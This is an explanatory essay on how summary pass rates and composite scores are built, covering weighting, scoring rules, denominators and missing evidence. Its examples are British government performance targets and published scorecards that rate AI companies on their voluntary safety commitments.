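# Summary pass rates for contract targets and AI safety commitments: weights, baselines and what the total hides

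## What a summary pass rate is and how one is built

A summary pass rate is a single figure showing what share of its targets or commitments an organisation has met. Governments publish these figures for public services, and outside researchers compile them to check whether companies have kept their promises. In 2002 the British Treasury reported that government departments had met or partly met 87% of their performance targets. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen AI companies on safety commitments made in 2023 and 2024, and the average score was 53%.

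Whether either number is evidence of performance depends on how it was built. The 87% rested on departments' assessments of their own results, as a Treasury minister confirmed in Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament. A sceptic would want to know whether the departments had judged themselves fairly, how hard the targets were, and how far short a "partly met" target had fallen. The 53% average reflects companies' conduct only as far as they publish what they do, because Wang and colleagues gave a company a point only where its public documents showed that it had done what it promised. A company that guarded its models well but did not publish how would score badly.

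### Items, weights and the formula

An item is one target, indicator or criterion that receives its own score. A pass rate is the number of items passed divided by the number of items counted. A composite score is any single figure that combines the scores on several items, and a pass rate is the simplest kind.

One formula covers nearly all of them. Number the items from 1 to n, write xᵢ for the score on item i, and write wᵢ for its weight, meaning how much that item counts. The composite score S is then

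S = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps S on the same scale as the item scores, so the weights need not add up to any particular total. If every weight is 1 and each item scores either 0 or 1, S is the plain pass rate, which is the number of passes divided by the number of items. OpenAI, for instance, satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators that Wang and colleagues used, a pass rate of 83.3%. The sixteen companies together had 256 passes out of a possible 480, which gives the 53%.

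Simply counting passes gives every item equal weight. This is a choice about how much each item matters, even if the person counting doesn't see it as one.

Scoring each item also requires a decision. In January 2003 Paul Boateng, the Treasury minister responsible for the targets, defended the 87% in the House of Commons with the example of a target that 75% of eleven-year-olds should meet the numeracy standard. He put the result at 73%, up from 62% under the previous government (Hansard, 2003). That item scores 0 under a strict pass mark, 1 under a rule that counts "partly met" as a pass, and about 0.85 under a rule that gives credit for progress, because the schools had covered 11 of the 13 percentage points they needed. A reasonable person could defend any of these scores, and each would produce a different total.

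### Why the items are unlike

The targets behind a pass rate usually differ in difficulty. Estelle Morris, who resigned as a minister after her department missed its literacy and numeracy targets, told MPs that politicians who expect punishment for a miss "will set low targets". Public Finance's *Morris and Boateng differ on worth of targets* reported that Boateng told the same hearing that any system with real ambition would contain some targets that departments were going to miss. If both were right, a rate close to 100% is a reason to check how hard the targets were before treating it as a success.

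They also differ in importance. The companies that signed the White House commitments agreed to join a forum for sharing safety practices and to protect their model weights, the numbers that a thief could copy and use to run the model. Joining a forum takes a signature, but protecting the weights against a determined intruder or a disloyal employee takes continuing work, and failure could be impossible to reverse.

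Public Service Agreements, the British scheme behind the 87%, began in 1998 as a way of tying extra spending to reform. The Health Foundation's *Public service agreements (PSAs)* lists pledges that include cutting hospital waiting lists by 100,000 and reducing premature deaths. These results are in different units, so they can't be added together until each is turned into a pass or a fail, which discards how large each success or miss was. A pass mark also hides how much a result had to change. A school district that begins at 74% and one that begins at 50% face very different tasks under the same 75% target.

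The quality of the evidence can vary from item to item, but a pass adds one to the count even when it rests on an unsatisfactory data system. In *Measuring up*, the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, examined the data systems behind a later set of these targets. It found weaknesses in 34% of the systems and judged a further 11% unsatisfactory.

Departments also have more control over some targets than others. A department can publish a document on time by its own efforts, but premature deaths depend on smoking, housing and much else that no single department controls. Wang and colleagues found a related problem among the AI companies. All sixteen had signed essentially the same text, including the commitment on model weights, although some of them largely do not develop models.

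In an invented example, a hospital's contract for looking after its buildings sets five targets. Supplier A misses only the generator test, and Supplier B misses only the deadline for its monthly report. A plain count gives both suppliers four out of five, despite the difference in what they missed.

| Target | Equal weight | Weight by importance | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the monthly report by the fifth working day | 1 | 1 | Pass | Fail |
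| Answer 90% of helpdesk calls within a minute | 1 | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| Finish 95% of routine repairs within five days | 1 | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| Keep 80% of ward managers satisfied | 1 | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| Start the backup generator within 15 seconds in every test | 1 | 6 | Fail | Pass |
| Score with equal weights | | | 80% | 80% |
| Score with weights by importance | | | 40% | 90% |

Under the plain count, a late report lowers the score as much as a generator that may leave an operating theatre in the dark. With a weight of 6 on the generator, Supplier A scores 4 ÷ 10, or 40%, and Supplier B scores 9 ÷ 10, or 90%. The 6 is a judgement, and a weight of 3 would give 57% and 86%, which keeps the suppliers in the same order but makes Supplier A look much less alarming.

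### The choices in order

Weights come fairly late in the work. Someone building a pass rate makes these choices, roughly in this order:

1. The builder splits each promise into items that a scorer can judge one at a time.
2. The denominator comes next, which means deciding whether targets that do not apply, or that nobody assessed, stay in the count.
3. Each item needs a baseline, the level of performance from which progress counts or against which someone set the target.
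4. Where the cases fall into subgroups, such as regions or types of patient, the builder decides whether to report them separately or to pool them.
5. Every item gets a weight, if only by default.
6. A combining rule turns the item scores into one figure and settles whether a good result on one item can make up for a bad result on another.
7. To test the figure, the builder recomputes it under other reasonable choices and looks at how far it moves.
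8. Last comes interpretation, the question of what the figure shows about real performance.

Mistakes made early are hard to repair later, since no weight can bring back an item that the builder left out of the denominator.

Official statisticians work through a similar list. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), prepared with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends an "ideal sequence" of ten steps, from defining the concept and selecting data, through missing values, weighting and sensitivity tests, to presenting the results. The handbook mainly concerns indexes that rank countries, where one indicator might count patents and another years of schooling, so one step is normalisation, which means putting unlike measures on a common scale. The pass mark serves this purpose in a scorecard of targets, though rather crudely.

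The handbook also calls for more work before the first item is chosen than most makers of pass rates put in. It asks the builder to define what the index should measure before looking at which data are available. The short version from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards*, says that defining the framework and the indicators may take up to two thirds of the total time.

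Some statisticians would rather publish the separate indicators without a total, because they regard the weights as arbitrary. The handbook describes their long dispute with people who think a total captures something real and wins the attention of policymakers. The hospital contract is a good example for the objectors, and the handbook lists the disguising of serious failings among the dangers of composite scores. But a reader faced with thirty separate results will also weigh them somehow, probably without noticing. Publishing every item score next to the total answers much of the objection, because anyone who dislikes the weights can then apply their own.

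### Contracts, voluntary commitments and safety frameworks

The most routine pass rates come from contracts. A key performance indicator, or KPI, is a measure in a contract that the buyer uses to judge the supplier. Service-level agreements between public bodies work in much the same way. EMSD's *Performance Targets* reports that a Hong Kong government trading fund achieved 95.6% overall compliance with its service-level targets in 1997/98. The fund had set itself a target of 95% for this overall rate.

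AI developers' promises are newer and looser. In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The text, in White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), covers

- red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it can go wrong;
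- sharing information about risks with other companies and governments;
- protecting unreleased model weights;
- rewarding outsiders who report flaws;
- helping users to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do;
- research on risks to society;
- using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The last of these concerns the benefits of AI more than its safety, though a plain count would give it the same weight as the rest. Where the July text mentioned particular models, it applied only to models more powerful than any released at the time.

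In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has eight paragraphs grouped under three outcomes: managing risks, being accountable for doing so, and being open about it. It also restates most of the White House list as current best practice, so adding the scores for both sets would count some promises twice. Its main additions are risk thresholds and a duty to publish a safety framework. The signatories promised to state the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. That last promise is hard to mark as a pass or a fail for a company whose models never come near the threshold, because the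 company has had no occasion to keep or break it.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, before the Seoul summit, and a company piloted the first such policy that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least twelve companies that had a safety framework by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year.

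### Promises made, promises kept and risks reduced

A scorecard of AI safety commitments may measure whether an organisation made a promise, whether it kept the promise, or whether keeping it reduced the risk. Each needs different evidence, and readers can rarely tell from a headline percentage which one the scorers measured.

To find out whether a company made a promise, a scorer reads what it published and judges whether it counts. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six Seoul signatories without a safety framework, but notes that IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices and that Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The scorer has to decide whether those two count. A scorer can also grade how much a company promised. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) did this for twelve developers and found that a company that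 adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54%, three times the median, which puts the median at about 18%. These scores grade what the companies wrote and don't measure whether they followed it, which the assessment concluded is often hard to determine because the wording is vague.

Evidence that a company kept its promise has to come from its conduct, or at least from credible records of it. The 53% figure is based on evidence of this kind, with the limitation that the records were the companies' own public documents. When a Seoul signatory publishes a safety framework, it keeps a promise it made at the summit and also makes new ones that nobody has yet checked.

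It is much harder to establish whether the risk fell. A company could hire red-teamers, publish their findings and release the model unchanged, which would keep its promises on testing and reporting without reducing the danger. The reverse happened with the numeracy target, which the government missed even though results rose by 11 points. British officials narrowed this gap between meeting targets and improving results by setting a larger share of targets for outcomes, such as health and life expectancy. That share rose from 15% of Public Service Agreement targets for 1999–2002 to 68% for 2001–04, according to National Audit Office (2001). The rest concerned things like the number of operations performed. Most of the White House commitments are similar to these, since they name activities such as testing and reporting. A health department can look up life expectancy, but the severe harms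 that safety frameworks address are meant never to happen, and their absence in a given year is weak evidence that a framework prevented them.

The answers can also move in opposite directions. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on an index published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The index's evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. A company that weakens a commitment can raise its rate of promises kept without changing its behaviour.

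## Turning commitments into items that can be scored

The White House commitments fill three pages, and much of the text describes good intentions without saying what a company would have to do to fulfil them. Anyone who wants to count kept promises therefore has to decide first what counts as keeping them. Wang and colleagues, whose study produced the 53% average, published their criteria, their score on every item and their reasons, so readers can follow each decision and work out how it affected the scores.

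### From eight commitments to 480 scores

The study split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, with two to seven for each commitment. The indicators take their wording directly from the White House text, which keeps the test close to what the companies had signed. Each of the 16 companies scored 1 or 0 on each indicator, based on its public documents, for a total of 480 scores.

Wang and colleagues collected each company's main documents, such as technical reports, safety policies and the "model cards" that describe a model's uses and limits. They then used a script to search Perplexity, an AI search engine, for anything each company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit each indicator, and checked the pages it found. They accepted only material the companies had published themselves, which excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this comparison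 fairer because every company could control its own score by choosing what to publish. They stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, so the scores predate the weakening of pledges to pause that Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Where an indicator concerned a particular model, the scorers judged the company by its flagship, the model they considered its most prominent or most capable. This was o1 for OpenAI and Gemini 1.0 for Google, although Google had released newer versions by then. A company could lose a point under this rule. Amazon failed the indicator on detecting insider threats because the scorers found no evidence specific to Nova, its flagship.

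Two of the four authors scored all 480 pairs independently, and each recorded a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%. All four authors then discussed the other 117 until they settled on a score for each.

Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people who handed out passes at random would also agree fairly often. If each of them passed 53% of the pairs, they would both pass a given pair 28% of the time and both fail it 22% of the time, which makes 50% agreement by luck. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how far the scorers got from luck towards perfect agreement:

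(0.756 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51

The scorers' initial agreement was therefore about halfway between chance and perfect. The exact value depends on each scorer's initial pass rate, which may not have been 53%. The 117 disputed pairs average about seven of the 30 indicators per company. Each indicator is worth 3.3 points, so discussion among the authors decided roughly a quarter of a typical company's score.

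They blame the disagreements mainly on ambiguous wording in the commitments and on how unevenly the companies document what they do. They wrote more precise criteria as disputes came up, which probably made the final scores more consistent but also means they settled some criteria after seeing the evidence.

### Uneven results

The sixteen companies averaged 53.3%, with a median of 50%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least fifteen months before it. Scores varied about as widely between commitments as between companies.

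| Commitment | Indicators | Passes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 59 of 64 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 72 of 112 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 35 of 64 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 34 of 64 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 11 of 32 | 34% |
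| Protecting model weights | 3 | 11 of 48 | 23% (17% in the abstract) |
| All commitments | 30 | 256 of 480 | 53% |

The 92% at the top includes many passes for companies that make no audio or visual models.

Pass rates on single indicators varied even more, from 0 to 100%. All sixteen companies passed for reporting what their models can do, which they have a commercial reason to publish anyway, but none passed for helping citizens understand AI. Under information sharing, every company passed for joining a forum, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed for sharing information with the government, because they had agreements that let the institute test their models. The 53% average for information sharing therefore combines an item that every company passed with one that almost all of them failed.

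### Yes-or-no scores and graded scores

Wang and colleagues scored each item yes or no because they wanted to break the commitments into pieces that a scorer could decide, and they expected narrow criteria to leave less room for opinion. They also reasoned that a scorer with only two options can concentrate on the line between them. They accept that yes-or-no scoring discards information, and suggest that others could use their published data to build finer scores.

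The yes-or-no rule gives no credit for partial compliance. To pass one of the red-teaming indicators, a company must test for every area of risk that the commitment lists. Amazon said that it tested its models for safety, security, privacy, truthfulness and fairness, but the scorers found no evidence that it tested whether a model could copy itself or what it might do with access to other tools. Amazon therefore scored 0, the same as Palantir, for which the scorers found no evidence of red-teaming at all.

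A graded scale would have separated the two. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used one in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which assessed twelve developers' safety frameworks for the research group SaferAI. Each criterion could earn 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 50% if it deals with it moderately well but leaves important gaps. The steps are smaller near the ends because, they argue, distinguishing no mention from a bare mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling efforts.

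Their scale also measures how firmly a company commits itself. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will", because a framework is supposed to let outsiders examine a company's plans before a danger arises, and they can't hold a company to something it only might do. In its framework, Meta said it would protect its models against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. A yes-or-no scorer has to decide whether that counts as a promise, while a graded scorer can give it partial marks. Marking down weak wording makes sense for scoring a policy's text but would make less sense for scoring conduct, since a company that said it "may" hire outside testers and then hired them has done as much as one that said it "will" and did.

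A graded scale gives scorers more boundaries to argue over. Stelling and colleagues concede that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage addresses a criterion "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%). One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others then reviewed all the scores. This procedure may well catch mistakes, but it doesn't produce an agreement rate like the 75.6%, so a reader can't tell how difficult the scale was to apply.

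Suppose a framework addresses every criterion moderately well and so scores 50% on the graded scale. Under yes-or-no scoring, it gets 100% if partial treatment counts as a pass and 0% if a pass requires substantial detail. The graded total avoids this jump, but a framework that treats half the criteria perfectly and ignores the rest would also get 50%, so readers need the item scores to tell the two frameworks apart.

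In its Seoul Commitment Tracker, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged whether each signatory had fulfilled its Seoul promises and gave each a letter grade. It reported that ten of the sixteen signatories "failed to publicly fulfill every component" of the commitment, which could mean that they missed all the components or only some. Meta was one of the ten, yet Stelling and colleagues list it among the companies that kept their promise to publish a framework, so the phrase must mean that signatories missed only some. The headline count puts Meta together with Mistral AI, which had published no framework. A middle verdict of "partly fulfilled" helps to separate such companies.

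The letter grades also reflect quality, which a count of fulfilled components cannot measure. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague at every company it examined. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six organisations got an F.

### Making a vague promise decidable

The White House signatories "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. No scorer can mark this commitment as written, because it sets no standard for how much power is enough. Wang and colleagues instead required that the company explicitly identify such a team and that its documents indicate the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

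Only Google and Inflection passed, on the evidence that they had made trust and safety assessments part of the process before a model's launch and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools to block malicious users. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee but failed because the scorers found no mention of a trust and safety team. Scale AI also failed, despite its new laboratory for safety, evaluation and alignment. These are defensible readings of the text, but the item now depends partly on what a company calls its teams, and a committee with the power to stop a launch might do more for safety than a well-staffed team without that power.

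Some items are stricter than the promises they are based on. The White House text describes a forum that "can facilitate" the sharing of information about risks, while the indicator requires a forum that actually shares it and restricts who may join. Seven companies passed, mostly as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

The score for the promise to reward outsiders who find flaws changed more than any other. Companies could either set up bounties or prizes for reporting weaknesses in AI systems, or include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programmes. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator. Adobe, Amazon, Google and Meta had extended their existing programmes, and Inflection had set up a new one, so all five got half marks, even though either option was enough to keep the promise as written. If the two options are scored as a single item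 that either one satisfies, eight of the sixteen companies pass, or 50%, instead of the published 34%.

Scorers can allow for alternatives fairly easily. When a developer can reach the same goal by different routes, Stelling and colleagues take the higher of two scores for some criteria. Before splitting a sentence into items, a builder should check whether its parts are joined by "and" or "or".

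Better drafting would prevent most of these problems. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Until governments write commitments this way, a score on a vague item will reflect the scorer's interpretation as well as the company's behaviour, so it is fairest to print that interpretation with the score.

### Credit for a step despite contrary conduct

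The same White House sentence commits companies to "protecting children". Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point because it works with Thorn, a non-profit that fights child sexual abuse, and with the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. They note, however, that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

They did this on purpose. To treat every company alike despite such vague wording, they credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also took steps in the opposite direction. They also say the result made them doubt whether commitments this broad mean much.

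The alternative, judging a company's record on children as a whole, would have been difficult. Encryption also protects users' privacy, which companies are meant to advance under the same commitment, so scorers would have had to decide how to weigh privacy against detection. They would also have needed outside evidence, because companies seldom publish the case against themselves. With only the companies' own documents, they could hardly have weighed both sides fairly for all sixteen.

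A pass on this item shows only that a company did something for children, which may not have been anything new. For Salesforce, the scorers cited its role in a task force against child abuse material, with a source from 2019, four years before the White House commitments. A scorecard that credits steps in this way could at least add a note to the item when the scorers know of contrary conduct. The authors noted Meta's encryption in their text, but a reader who sees only the 1 in the grid won't know about it.

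### Scoring silence as failure

Scorers in this study could give a zero either because they judged the relevant documents inadequate or because they found none. Companies promised to publish information in only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a company could have kept the other seven in full and still scored zero on them if it published nothing about them.

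They defend the rule on the grounds that the companies made these promises in public and have spoken in favour of transparency. It also makes practical sense, because a company with poor results would do best to hide them if silence carried no penalty.

The rule is hardest to defend on security. A company that explains in detail how it guards its model weights may help a thief, and some companies may have no right to disclose what they have told a government. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights, which suggests the others could disclose more without much risk. This argument is persuasive for a general statement that access is limited, but less so for the details of a programme to catch disloyal staff. OpenAI's entry on insider threats reads "No evidence found" and cites an article about the company hiring someone to investigate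 its own employees. Under the study's rules, an outside article could not earn the point, but it gives some reason to think OpenAI was doing more than its score of zero suggests.

Counting missing evidence as failure can greatly lower a company's total. Stability AI, which makes image generators, passed 11 of the 30 indicators, or 37%. For six of its 19 failures, the scorers found something relevant and explained why it fell short, such as a training programme for students that ran only once. For the other 13, they recorded only that they had found no relevant evidence. Three of those 13 belong to the public reporting commitment, which a company breaks by publishing nothing. For the remaining ten, nobody outside the company knows what it did. If it had done all ten, its score would be 21 out of 30, or 70%.

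The published 37% is therefore the bottom of a range, and a careful scorecard would show both ends. If a company has P passes and U items with no evidence either way, out of N items, its true rate lies between P ÷ N and (P + U) ÷ N. The range is wide for companies that disclose little, which gives them a reason to disclose more without accusing them of failures that nobody has shown.

Relying on documents also favours companies that describe their work well. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but failed both indicators because it didn't say enough about what they covered or how it had organised them. Stability AI passed on external red-teaming because it had taken part in one event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. The White House text asks for outside testing of all major releases, which neither company had shown.

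### Why item scores have to be public

In their published paper, Wang and colleagues give two different averages for the commitment on protecting model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. In both places they say that eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, and in the results they add that the best companies scored 66.7%, or two indicators out of three.

These statements can't all be true. Sixteen companies and three indicators make 48 possible passes. Eleven companies scored zero, and if the other five each passed two indicators, there would be 10 passes. The average could not be higher than 10 ÷ 48, or 20.8%.

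The appendices to the longer version of the paper explain the discrepancy. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, Palantir, which sells data analysis software, did not develop frontier models, so they gave it a pass by default on all three indicators. One version of their results grid includes these passes, and another shows Palantir at zero.

| How Palantir scores | Total passes | Average | Companies at zero | Best score |
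|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes by default | 11 of 48 | 22.9% | 10 | 100% |
| Three fails | 8 of 48 | 16.7% | 11 | 66.7% |

Each row is consistent by itself, but in the published results the average comes from the upper row and the rest of the description comes from the lower one.

The same mix-up affects the overall scores. The results list Palantir at 36.7%, in a five-way tie just above Apple, while the full grid, which includes the default passes, has it in tenth place at 46.7%. Scale AI scores 36.7% in the results and 40% in the grid, where it passes the item on sharing information with other companies even though the appendix explains why it should fail. The company scores listed in the results average 52.5%, but the stated mean of 53.3% matches the grid. The abstract in the paper gives a mean of 54%, and the abstract on the journal's page for Wang and colleagues' paper gives 52%.

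None of this changes the main findings. Protecting model weights comes last under either treatment, and the overall average differs by less than a percentage point between the two sets of company scores. Palantir's score, however, differs by ten points. Someone who had only the published conference paper, which leaves out the appendices, could notice the contradiction but couldn't find its cause.

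Published reasons also let readers compare how companies were scored on the same indicator. Anthropic passed the indicator on covering every listed risk, which Amazon failed for lack of evidence on self-replication and tool use. The reason given for Anthropic's pass mentions national security, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, and trust and safety, but not self-replication or tool use. Another entry for Anthropic does refer to tests of autonomous replication, and readers can check the sources for evidence on tool use.

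Stelling and colleagues published a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each of their 780 pairs of a developer and a criterion, which came to more than 100,000 words. Most scorecards need only a single file with one row per item, giving the score, the reason and the source, as long as the builder calculates every average in the text from that file and publishes the file with the total.

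## Choosing the denominator: targets that do not apply, were not assessed or were not selected

A pass rate depends on which targets are counted. Whoever calculates it may leave out targets that nobody assessed, that don't apply to the organisation, or that seemed too minor to report. Any of these omissions can change the rate by ten points or more, even if performance stays the same.

### How the Treasury got 87% and then 93%

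In December 2002 Howard Flight, a Conservative MP, asked the Treasury for the calculation behind its 87%. Boateng's reply, in Hansard (2002), was short. The Treasury had taken the number of targets "met or partly met" and divided it by the number assessed, which gave 169 out of 194. Departments had since "met or nearly met" another 11, which raised the count to 180:

169 ÷ 194 = 87.1%

180 ÷ 194 = 92.8%

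The Treasury had counted partial success as a pass and left unassessed targets out of the denominator. The 93% figure rests on an even looser standard, because it also includes near misses and late results. Gordon Brown, the Chancellor, left out the word "partly" when he told a committee of MPs that month that 87% of the targets "were met on time", according to Public Finance's *Brown defends targets as a tool for improvement* (2002).

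Ministers avoided saying how many targets departments had met in full. In April 2002 the Liberal Democrat MP Matthew Taylor asked for separate totals of targets met, missed, on course and off course. Andrew Smith, then the minister responsible, answered that departments published their own progress and that the Treasury would provide an overall analysis in future reports (Hansard, 2002). The following January Taylor asked how many of the targets claimed as met had been met only in part, and Boateng repeated the combined 87% (Hansard, 2003). The number fully met was therefore 169 at most, and probably a good deal lower.

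Even a target reported as met may not have been fully met. One target was to have no five-, six- or seven-year-olds in classes of more than 30 by September 2001. In a July 2003 debate (Hansard, 2003), Michael Howard, who spoke for the opposition on the economy, said that 8,000 of them were still in such classes at that date. Brown replied that there had been 450,000 when the government took office, and that it had met the target. On these figures the number fell by 98%, a remarkable result but still short of the target of zero.

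The calculation also covered only 194 of the "over 500" targets announced in HM Treasury's *Public services for the future* (1998), or fewer than four in ten. According to HSJ (2003), a magazine for health service managers, a parliamentary committee that examined the 87% in 2003 called it valid but misleading because it covered only the main targets and excluded those without performance data. Boateng's answer did not show how many of the 300 or more missing targets were left out for each reason.

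Meanwhile, the opposition claimed that the government had failed to meet 38% of its 1998 targets. Tony Wright, who chaired the committee, told MPs that the committee had traced every target through departmental reports to settle the matter (Hansard, 2004). It found that either both sides or neither could be called right, depending on what "partly met" and "not yet met" meant.

Two invented breakdowns show how both could be right. Suppose departments fully met 120 of the 194 targets and partly met another 49. The government gets its 87% by counting both groups as met, and the opposition gets 38% by counting the 49 as failures along with the 25 that were missed. Or suppose departments fully met all 169, but nobody could assess a further 79 targets. If those 79 count as failures, 104 out of 273 have failed, which is again 38%. Readers therefore can't tell from the two percentages whether the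 government often fell slightly short of its targets or often failed to measure them.

Howard counted targets that could not be evaluated as missed. He told the House that more than a third of the 1998 targets "have not been met", but later in the same speech he cited a memorandum which, he said, showed that the government had missed or been unable to evaluate more than a third. Failing to measure a target may be bad management, but it isn't evidence that the service got worse.

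Targets can also leave the count because someone else has taken them over or because they aren't due yet. The Home Office had 31 targets from 1998. By September 2002 it had achieved 19, transferred six and rolled six forward into later agreements, according to a written answer in Hansard (2002). Five of the six rolled forward had no completion date between 1998 and 2001.

| Targets in the count | Achieved | Rate |
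|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 19 | 61% |
| Without the six it transferred | 19 of 25 | 76% |
| Also without the five that were not yet due | 19 of 20 | 95% |

The last row is the fairest measure of whether the Home Office kept to its deadlines. The first row better shows how much of the 1998 programme the department had itself delivered by 2002. Public Finance's *Whitehall surprises by meeting ambitious PSAs* (2000) reports that Smith told MPs in 2000 that departments had met 90% of their targets with yearly deadlines. His figure resembles the last row because it left out longer-term targets.

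### Putting limits on what nobody assessed

The limits that apply to a company's undisclosed conduct also apply to unassessed targets. If p of n assessed targets passed and another u were not assessed, the true pass rate lies between p ÷ (n + u), if every unassessed target failed, and (p + u) ÷ (n + u), if every one passed. These limits differ by the share of all targets that nobody assessed.

The Treasury's 169 passes out of 194 give the published rate of 87.1%. If another 20 main targets were not assessed (an invented number, since the Treasury's answer gave none), the rate across all 214 would be at least 169 ÷ 214, or 79.0%, if all 20 failed, and at most 189 ÷ 214, or 88.3%, if all 20 passed. The published rate is very close to the upper limit. This will happen with any high pass rate, because it can't rise much even if all the missing targets passed, but it can fall much further if they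 all failed.

Publishing 87% without a range amounts to assuming that the unassessed targets did as well as the assessed ones. If only half of the 20 unassessed targets succeeded, the rate would be 179 ÷ 214, or 83.6%. The Treasury's figure both leaves out unassessed targets and counts partly met ones as passes, and the effects of these two decisions add together. If 49 targets were only partly met, as in the invented breakdown above, and only full success counted as a pass, the bottom of the range, where none of the 20 succeeded, would drop to 120 ÷ 214, or 56%.

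For the whole set of at least 500 targets, the limits on the pass rate are too wide to be much use. If there were exactly 500 targets, 306 of them were left out of the count, and the rate could be anything from 34% to 95%. Most of those 306 may have been minor, in which case a builder could reasonably exclude them, but readers need to know that the 87% describes 194 main targets.

Whether the same-rate assumption is fair depends on why the assessments are missing. Howard's speech included examples of both innocent and suspicious gaps. Two departments couldn't assess their progress towards a target to set a target for the time between arrest and sentence, which sounds more like poor drafting than poor performance. He also said that the Department for Transport had made no overall assessment of its target for punctual trains when one train in four ran late. Howard chose his examples to embarrass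 the government. Still, departments that assess themselves have a reason to put off an assessment if the result would be bad, so a cautious reader should expect the true rate to be somewhat below the published one.

### Passes for promises that do not apply

A vacuous pass is a pass for a commitment that does not apply to the organisation being scored. The clearest examples come from the White House commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images, on which Wang and colleagues reported an average of 92.2%. Fourteen of the sixteen companies scored 100%, but eight of them passed because their flagship products do not generate sound or images. Those eight were Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI.

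With four indicators each, these eight companies account for 32 of the 59 passes on the commitment. Amazon received one more, on marking audio, because its Nova model did not produce any. More than half of the passes were therefore given where there was nothing to mark. Wang and colleagues report an average of 83.9% for the eight companies that do make such models, which matches 26 passes out of 31 when Amazon's audio indicator is excluded. This is still the highest average of any commitment, well above the 64% for public reporting, so the finding that companies did best on marking still holds.

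The effect on individual companies is larger. Inflection, which makes a chatbot, passed 11 of the 30 indicators in the study, and four of those passes were vacuous. It scores

- 11 ÷ 30 = 36.7% if the four count as passes;
- 7 ÷ 30 = 23.3% if they count as failures;
- 7 ÷ 26 = 26.9% if they leave the count altogether.

Scale AI has the same three figures based on the reasons in its own appendix table, although the combined grid lists a twelfth pass. Palantir's scores change more because it also received default passes on protecting model weights.

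| Company | Vacuous passes | Counted as passes | Counted as failures | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 80.0% | 66.7% | 76.9% |
| Google | 0 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Palantir | 7 | 46.7% | 23.3% | 30.4% |
| Adobe | 0 | 36.7% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Inflection | 4 | 36.7% | 23.3% | 26.9% |

Adobe and Inflection tie in the published results, but Adobe earned its four passes by building tools that attach a record of origin to images and other media, while Inflection's four were vacuous. Vacuous passes also raise a low score more than a high one. Compared with removing the items, four of them add 9.7 points to Inflection's score but only 3.1 to Anthropic's, because Anthropic passed most of its other indicators. The sixteen companies have 36 vacuous passes in total. The overall average is 53.3% with those passes, 49.5% with the items removed and 45.8% if they count as failures.

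There is a case for leaving the passes in if the question is whether signatories broke their word. The White House text covers sound and images "created by any of their publicly available systems", so a company with no such systems has broken no promise. Most readers, though, will take a percentage as a measure of what companies did, and Inflection did nothing here. Counting the items as failures is worse, because it penalises a company for not making a product.

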